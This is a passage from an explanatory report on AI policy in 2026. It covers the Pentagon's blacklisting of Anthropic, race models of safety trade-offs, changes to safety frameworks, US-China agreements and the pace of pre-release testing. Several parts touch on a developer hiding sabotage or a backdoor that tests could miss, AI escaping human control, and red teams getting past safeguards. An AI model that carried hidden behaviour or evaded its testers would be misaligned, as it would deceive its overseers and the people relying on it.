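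Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. The commercial version of Claude has three safeguards: training that shapes the model's behavior, software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. In the government version, the monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The company also cannot read the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivery. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know.

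Anthropic was asking the Pentagon for a promise that the company could not check, though Hegseth accused it of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. If the Pentagon had broken the agreement, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from an insider or a journalist.

### From negotiation to blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential.

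Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then made the designation, the first for an American company according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence.

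The formal decision came on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, although the department's own rules call for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. Michael was also the official negotiating with Anthropic. The day after the decision, he wrote to Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

### Two courts disagree

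Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had invoked two separate laws.

| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the armed forces code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the penalties | 8 April: left the exclusion in force |
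| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had not given the company a hearing first. The government's explanation had also changed during the case. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not do this, the government argued that the company might "poison" a future version instead. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, and that the government now accepted that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models.

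The appeals court was more willing to trust the Pentagon's judgement. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. He held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

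Sabotage by Anthropic is technically possible, because tests cover only a sample of a model's behaviour and could miss something its developer had hidden. But any supplier could do the same, and the government has not produced evidence that Anthropic planned to. A company planning sabotage would also have had little reason to announce its objections beforehand.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with most other agencies and with defence contractors in their non-defence work.

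Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending in mid-November. The company argues that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for using a dictionary to define key terms when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

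### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon had trouble doing without Claude after banning it. In March, after the ban, The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command was using Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. In October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. They noted that the military was relying more on OpenAI's models, but press reports described a struggle to remove Claude from critical systems.

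Replacing one model with another is difficult partly for technical reasons. Engineers have to rewrite instructions that worked with the old model, test the results and get security approval again. It took months to get ChatGPT onto even the unclassified GenAI.mil.

Meanwhile, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newer work. In April the company introduced Mythos, a model offered for defensive cybersecurity, and NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began to deploy it. Whatever its long-run effect on suppliers, the penalty has so far slowed adoption by forcing the military to replace a model that worked.

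### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed", and the two sides later revised some of the wording on surveillance and weapons.

On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The companies were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and the start-up Reflection AI. All seven accepted "lawful use" terms, according to TechRadar's *7 of the biggest names in AI*.

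OpenAI says its contract still rules out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. On paper, those limits go further than the two Anthropic insisted on. But The Intercept concludes that the deal permits any use the government considers legal. Both accounts could be accurate if the contract bans only surveillance and weapons that are already illegal.

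Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) in March that he was "not confident in the language at all". Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic. The public cannot tell whether his doubts are justified without the full contract.

Even less is known about the limits on Google and xAI. The records released by September contain no oversight section for either company, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the government had not yet handed over their contracts for classified networks.

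Under an "any lawful use" clause, the law sets the limits on how a model is used, and the government can reinterpret the law or help to change it. The main rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, not a statute, and in June Trump told the department to update the directive within 90 days. If a contract bans only whatever the rules forbid at the time, loosening a rule automatically permits more uses, even if the model has not become more reliable. A supplier could prevent this by writing into the contract the rules in force on the day it is signed.

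### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Part of the Pentagon's argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Michael has said that no single private company should set the military's rules. Khlaaf, a critic of the Pentagon's AI plans, is also uneasy about companies making wartime decisions that are the state's responsibility.

Officials also raised a practical objection, telling Axios that the military could not argue over individual uses with a supplier before or after each operation. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander could work that way during an attack. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

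The Pentagon says it does not want to do either of the things Anthropic refused to allow. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, a written ban would have changed little in practice. The Pentagon's resistance makes more sense as a matter of principle, or as a way to avoid later arguments over what counts as "mass" or "autonomous".

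Anthropic's strongest argument for its limits is reliability. A manufacturer that knows its product fails in certain conditions would normally warn the buyer, and might refuse to sell it for use in those conditions. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and where they fail, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The argument applies better to weapons than to surveillance. Engineers can test whether a model identifies targets accurately enough, and a company could lift the limit if the model passed. How much surveillance a free country should accept is a political question that Congress has a better claim than Anthropic to answer, though Anthropic need not sell its help with surveillance before Congress decides.

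The two sides agree on more than their public insults suggest. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the Pentagon's side, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer 2026). He objects when a supplier of critical systems keeps control over their lawful military uses. Both sides therefore accept that the Pentagon and Anthropic could have stopped working together.

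They dispute everything the government did beyond that. Ending the contract would have given the Pentagon full control over its own operations, and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic added nothing to that control. The government's argument about dependence is stronger. With only one frontier model on the classified networks, a refusal could leave troops without a substitute for months. That is a good reason to use several suppliers and settle the limits before deployment, but a weak reason to punish a supplier whose limits the Pentagon had known about from the start.

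### Whether the penalty makes other companies less careful

The dispute gives rival companies reason to hesitate before setting limits of their own. Anthropic told the court that the full penalties would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers told it they were worried about the designation, and one partner with a contract worth millions a year switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk.

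Trump's June memorandum could make such penalties routine. It tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's policies on national security AI. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

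But other companies had begun to loosen their rules well before the dispute. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in 2024, and Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons the following year. Competition for defence work may explain why they accepted the clause in 2026, with or without the threat of a penalty. Anthropic's example has not been wholly discouraging either. The company kept its two limits, and its third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier, though Lin's injunction had spared it the broadest penalties. OpenAI advertised similar limits the day after Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, so it evidently did not think it too dangerous to state limits publicly.

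Limits on use are different from the caution that affects the pace of research. Allowing the Pentagon to use OpenAI's current model for any lawful purpose does not help OpenAI finish its next one sooner. Anthropic loosened its safety framework in the month of the ultimatum, but that framework covers training and release, not what customers do. The penalty could affect research and testing indirectly, because a company afraid of being labelled hostile might play down a fault or deliver a new version before its testers have finished. No public evidence shows that any company has done so.

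The dispute has made it riskier to refuse the Pentagon, and rivals have taken Anthropic's place on terms that look looser. Researchers would need the unredacted contracts from before and after February 2026 to show that the penalty changed the rivals' behaviour. The penalty would be a likely cause if companies had asked for firm limits in January and dropped them in March, but not if they had never asked for them.

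An outside laboratory could also test the models by putting the same dangerous requests to successive government versions and to the matching commercial ones. If refusals fell only in the government versions, and fell most at the companies that depend most on federal contracts, that would suggest that pressure from the customer had weakened the safeguards. The clearest evidence against the theory would be a supplier that refused the Pentagon a lawful use and kept its contract.

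## Why rivals cut back on safety, and whether competition with China justifies the speed

A company that holds back a model for a month of extra tests may lose customers, investors and researchers to a rival that doesn't wait. Governments likewise worry about falling behind rival countries. Hegseth's memo describes military AI as a race, and many American officials cite competition with China to justify the speed. Whether they are right depends partly on how competitors behave in a race and partly on how close China is to the United States in AI.

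### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team decides how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. Later papers often start from this simple model.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ |
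| µ | How much capability matters compared with cutting corners |
| s | The safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's s is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so the losers' precautions make no difference. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 after a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

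Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.2. The weaker team would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to match that score. Winning would then be worth 0.3 to it on average. Letting the stronger team win is also worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so the weaker team has no reason to compete. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.7, the weaker team could win with a level of almost 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.35 it would get by losing. The stronger team therefore stays at 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

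In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the weaker team's capability were 0.7, the lead would shrink to 0.1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would double to 80%.

Now suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut also adds x to the risk if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(e × n). Two fully hostile teams (e = 1) with µ = 1 would each choose a safety of 0.5.

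The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Hostility always adds to the risk. More teams usually do too, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team seldom beats four others.

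Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own strength or their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks. The model is useful for showing what raises or lowers the risk, but its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or µ for real companies.

### What later models and experiments add

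In the original model, each team chooses its level of safety once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, from a pause to full speed, while a safety threshold slowly rises. The danger to both firms depends on how far the leading firm has gone beyond the threshold.

If the danger is low, both firms race forever. At intermediate levels, racing and holding back are both equilibria, so the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. In the equilibrium where they hold back, firms pause when they are slightly above the threshold but race if they are already far beyond it. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. But a race is still possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can go, so funding more of it may not prevent a race by itself.

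*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. This need not contradict the earlier finding. In a single contest, knowing that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners. When firms choose repeatedly, each also needs to see whether the other is keeping to the slower pace, and secrecy prevents that. The review also cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts them toward speed.

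People behave somewhat as the models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had volunteers play a game in which they raced for a prize. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game with AI models as players, describes the rules. In each round, a player moves forward 1 step by choosing "Safe" or 1.5 steps by choosing "Unsafe", but every "Unsafe" choice raises the chance that the player loses everything at the end. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average.

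Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose "Unsafe", and players also responded to their opponent's last move. This suggests that a company's caution depends on its position in the race as well as its attitude to risk. The game is a poor model of companies, though, because the players were volunteers playing for a prize, without engineers, lawyers or a board, and a disaster hurt only the player who took the risk.

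### How well the race describes AI companies

No single company has won the commercial AI market so far. Several developers sell similar models, and the revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI grew in the same quarter. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes such a market more closely, with teams sharing the income in proportion to their speed, so coming second isn't ruinous. The winner-takes-all version would become more realistic if AI did most AI research, because a small lead could then grow quickly. Developers who expect this have a reason to race now, even if today's market has room for all of them.

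Safety work also doesn't always slow development much. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced safeguards called ASL-3, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says it did this alone and "at reasonable costs". Some safety work also improves the product, since a model that follows instructions reliably is worth more to a business. The strictest measures are harder to reconcile with speed. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

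Customers can reward safety they notice, such as fewer wrong answers or leaks, but they are less likely to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which only the careless team suffers from its own disaster. That assumption fits a faulty product that drives buyers away. An AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon would be closer to the shared disaster in Armstrong's version.

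The Pentagon's choice of suppliers suggests that safety ratings matter little to some large buyers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. The next month the Pentagon gave its staff access to xAI's Grok. The grades are open to dispute. Mistral told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own controls. The index also doesn't show a uniform decline, since Meta rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

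### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety frameworks take competitors' behaviour into account. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. The conditions are stricter than a promise to match the least careful rival, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

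Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has changed more. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces its clauses on rivals. The first version, from September 2023, let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, required only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

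On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause if it could not keep the risk from its models acceptably low. It remained committed to the ASL-3 safeguards regardless of what rivals did, but turned several stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry. Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use the same day, but Anthropic's published reasons concern other developers and public policy, not the Pentagon.

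Anthropic's main reason closely resembles the race model. The company argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The company also blamed slow government action and tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

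That July version sets out what Anthropic will do once models become "highly capable", which roughly means that they could replace all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Show strong evidence that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay if necessary, until the lead is gone |
| Every competitor with such a model can show strong safety | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay if necessary |
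| One competitor has a better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment nearly matches the model's rule that a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. It requires clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such an AI model, while the second requires strong evidence about every competitor. Neither would apply if several companies were close together and at least one was careless. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

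Williams and Freund first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They argue that the old pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could mean a costly pause. They also value the risk reports Anthropic must now publish. But they fear that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return, and they think that Anthropic, by its own argument, should press harder for regulation.

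Competition seems able to raise safety standards as well as lower them. Within months of Anthropic's first framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and by spring 2026 eleven other companies had done so. Companies seem willing to copy one another's precautions while these are easy to follow, and to make them conditional once they might require a long delay.

### The statement against Anthropic

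Critics doubt that competition explains the whole change. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, and that its policy had never adequately addressed the harm current chatbots do. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September, saying that the companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety, according to Fortune (2026).

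On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI that it warns could escape human control, of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and staff, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center also said Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

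The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that there were more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. Anthropic had meanwhile sold shares for more than $81 billion, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

The charge of racing is hard to deny, since Anthropic's share prospectus presents self-improving AI as central to its plans. The word "quietly" is less fair, because Anthropic published a long explanation the day it changed the policy. But Williams and Freund point out that many people had taken the old pledge as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. The deeper disagreement is about whether a careful company does more good at the front of a race than outside it. Anthropic's answer depends on it being more careful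 than whoever would take its place, which is harder to believe each time it weakens a promise.

### How close China is

The argument that competition with China justifies speed has four premises: China is close behind in AI, better AI would give a decisive military advantage, slowing down would lose that advantage, and losing it would be worse than the dangers of haste. A slowdown could make sense if any of them is false.

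The first claim is well supported for models. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Alibaba produced almost as many notable models in 2025 as Google did, and GLM 5.3, the model that built the attacks on Firefox, comes from Z.ai.

China is further behind in computing power. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Anthropic spent roughly eleven times as much on research compute in 2025 as China's Z.ai, assuming Z.ai kept spending at the rate it did in the first half of the year. Larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba can afford more than Z.ai, and the Chinese state has put large sums into the industry.

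Chinese developers learn from American models, as Anthropic says MiniMax did from Claude, and this can keep them close behind without enabling them to overtake. If much of China's progress depends on copying, faster American research speeds up China's progress too, and the gap in months may hardly grow however much American companies spend. But China could stop depending on American models if it finds its own methods or buys enough chips. Comparisons of released models also miss anything that either country keeps secret.

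China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes little about how its units use AI, and it has not fought a major war since 1979. Its doctrine describes "intelligentised" warfare, and a 2017 government plan set a goal for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. These plans are better evidence of what China wants to do with AI than of what its forces already do.

### Whether the best model wins wars

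AI could help a military find targets, plan operations and direct more drones than people could control by hand. Commanders' use of Claude in the bombing of Iran suggests that they found it useful, but the United States was far stronger than Iran, so the war provides little evidence of how much AI would help in a fight between equals.

Putting AI to use may matter more than having the best model. In 1940 France and Britain together had at least as many tanks as Germany, but German commanders concentrated theirs and equipped them with radios, and France fell in six weeks. Militaries can also be slow to adopt AI. Four months separate the best closed and open-weight models, and ChatGPT took longer than that to reach GenAI.mil after OpenAI's announcement. An army that deployed a slightly worse model immediately could have more up-to-date AI in the field than one that waited for the best.

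Hegseth's 30-day rule makes sense on this view, but the argument does not support a faster race to build frontier models. The same argument is also a reason to test systems, because soldiers who do not trust a system will not rely on it in combat.

Cyber operations are the clearest exception. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is useful almost as soon as it exists, without new equipment or much training, so even a few months' lead could matter. The other exception is AI that speeds up its own development, which could turn a few months' lead into a much larger one. People who expect AI to speed itself up this way tend to find the second premise convincing, while people who expect armies to absorb AI slowly tend not to.

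### What a slowdown would cost

A slowdown doesn't have to use up the whole lead. If the United States is four months ahead, its developers could spend an extra month on safety and still be three months ahead, provided China kept its pace. If Chinese developers depend on copying American models, they would slow down as well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model of two states in which the leader can pause from a position of strength, while the one behind is tempted to cut corners.

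A single company has much less room to slow down. The four-month gap is between the best closed models and open-weight ones, and the leading American developers are closer than that to one another. If one developer paused alone, an American rival would overtake it long before a Chinese one did. Competition with China is therefore an argument against a long national slowdown, but American companies are less cautious mainly because they compete with each other, and they could in principle reduce that pressure by agreeing to slow down together.

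The objection to this is that delays tend to grow. Testers may find a fault with no known fix, which can stretch a planned one-month delay to six months. A lead that depends on secret methods can also vanish if someone steals them. Officials who fear these outcomes can reasonably prefer short, fixed delays, but that fear seems a weaker reason to skip a test that takes a few days.

### Comparing defeat with disaster

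The last premise is mostly a judgement about enmity, the e of the race model. Suppose haste raises America's chance of arriving first from 50% to 80%, but lowers the chance that the winning AI is safe from 95% to 80%. With the model's payoffs, each option is worth:

chance of safety × (1 − e × chance of losing)

If a Chinese success would be as bad as a disaster (e = 1), haste is worth 0.64 and caution 0.475, so haste is better. If it would be much less bad (e = 0.3), haste is worth 0.75 and caution 0.81, so caution is better. The two are equal when e is about 0.48. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how two people who agree about every risk can still disagree about the policy because they differ on how bad a Chinese success would be.

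The answer also depends on what China does. If China speeds up in response and America's chance of winning falls back to 50%, speeding up has only added danger, and both countries would have done better to hold back, however hostile they are. But if China would race anyway, American caution might only increase China's chance of arriving first.

Some models build the case for speed into their assumptions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines each country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under that definition, any pause makes a country less secure, and both countries cut alignment work to the minimum. But the formula leaves out the risk of a disaster that hurts both countries, which is central to the debate over whether competition justifies speed.

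Racing also directly reduces the time for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if AI progress doubles in speed, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety research before the next arrives. They would need to work twice as productively to learn as much at each level of capability. AI assistants might make that possible, but they would also speed up the rest of AI research.

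A Chinese victory is a serious concern because a government that censors its citizens and threatens Taiwan could use superior AI to do more of both. But this does not justify every risk the United States might take, because an AI that nobody controls would not protect Taiwan or anyone else. The case for speed is strongest for ordinary military systems, where haste might cause accidents but probably not a catastrophe, and weakest for the most powerful future models, where both sides could lose.

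### The security dilemma and what the two governments have agreed

Two countries can end up in a race that neither wants. When one state arms for its own protection, its rival may feel threatened and arm as well, which leaves both less secure. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. For example, American officials describe limits on chip exports as a precaution, but Chinese officials can take them as an attempt to hold their country back and a reason to build their own chips faster.

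AI makes the problem worse because intentions are hard to see. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot see whether a data centre is training an office assistant or a system that plans strikes. A model that finds software flaws can be used to repair them or exploit them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

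How much diplomacy can achieve depends on what each side wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country prefers to race even if it knows the other will stop. In a trust dilemma, each would stop if it could be sure the other would. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites Katzke and Futerman, who argue that AI is a trust dilemma because a race raises the risk of great-power war and loss of control for everyone. If they are right, inspections and open channels could change the outcome, but these measures would help much less if either government believed it could win safely.

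After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a line for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). They also created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical texts from both sides, except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

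After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This appears to go further than the 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

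An incident line could stop one side from mistaking a malfunctioning drone for an attack, so it is worth having even if the race continues. But none of these agreements limits how fast either country trains models or buys weapons. The promise to keep humans in charge is also vague. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. It might require an officer to approve every target, or only to launch a swarm that then picks its own targets. Both governments could count even the single operator of the Camp Blanding swarm as human involvement.

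## Whether companies' safety tests keep pace with their models

The agreements between Washington and Beijing leave developers to decide how long to test a model before releasing it. Developers run most of the tests themselves and invite a few outsiders to run additional ones. In the 2025 and 2026 cases with published figures, the outsiders had between three working days and three weeks for testing. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models every two or three months.

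### How developers test a model before release

| Step | Who does it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing threats | The developer, in its safety framework | Done in advance and revised every few months or years |
| Measuring abilities | The developer's staff and specialists it hires | Six months for GPT-4 in 2023, reportedly days by 2025 |
| Testing safeguards | Attack teams inside and outside the company | Two days to several weeks |
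| Outside review | Government institutes and independent groups | Three working days to three weeks |
| Release decision | The developer's leaders | Three to six days between outside results and launch, in two known cases |

Most safety frameworks set thresholds for help with biological or chemical weapons, for cyberattacks, and for AI that can do AI research by itself. For cyberattacks, OpenAI reserves its "Critical" level for models with abilities such as finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and building working attacks on them without human help. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other features the frameworks tend to share, including conditions for halting a release and an intention to measure a model's full abilities.

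To find those full abilities, testers often use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and they give it tools and a high limit on computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising this limit changed which tasks AI agents could solve and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. A quick test that uses little computing power is therefore likely to make a model look less dangerous than it is.

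Red teams then attack the safeguards as a criminal or spy might, looking for ways to get help that the model should refuse. A model that withstands one team may still fail against the next. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that got past even the best-defended systems.

Outside reviewers repeat some of this work and add tests of their own. The British government set up AISI in 2023, which studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in 2024, and in July 2026 they jointly found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in cyber ability. Independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research also test models for developers.

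These reviewers usually see much less than the developer does. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as "black-box" access, where testers can send requests and read the answers but cannot look inside the model. With "white-box" access, they could study the model's internal workings and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. They could also find more if they knew which tests the developer had already run. Developers worry about leaks and demands on their staff, but Charnock and colleagues think methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms, would probably address both concerns.

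The developer then decides whether to release the model. OpenAI launched o1-preview three days after METR finished its tests, and GPT-5 six days after METR shared preliminary results. A serious problem found that late would be hard to fix without postponing the launch.

### What keeping pace would mean

One way to judge whether testing keeps pace is to compare the time testers get for each release with the time the work needs. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most of the severe risks it covers.

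Whether safety tests keep pace also depends on how long a test stays useful compared with how long it takes to build a harder one. Once the best models pass a test nearly every time, it does little to measure how much stronger the next model is.

The last comparison concerns how long a developer takes to reduce a danger after finding it. The developer keeps pace if its mitigation works before anyone gets hurt, even if testers found the danger late.

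### How much time testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, says that testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. Another summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), adds that the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, and that OpenAI was also devoting fewer resources to testing.

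Published figures for outside testers are more mixed. miclchen collected them for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* from company and testers' documents, with help from an AI model, and checked only some of the entries. The table shows a selection, plus a newer figure for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Recruited experts | About ten weeks |
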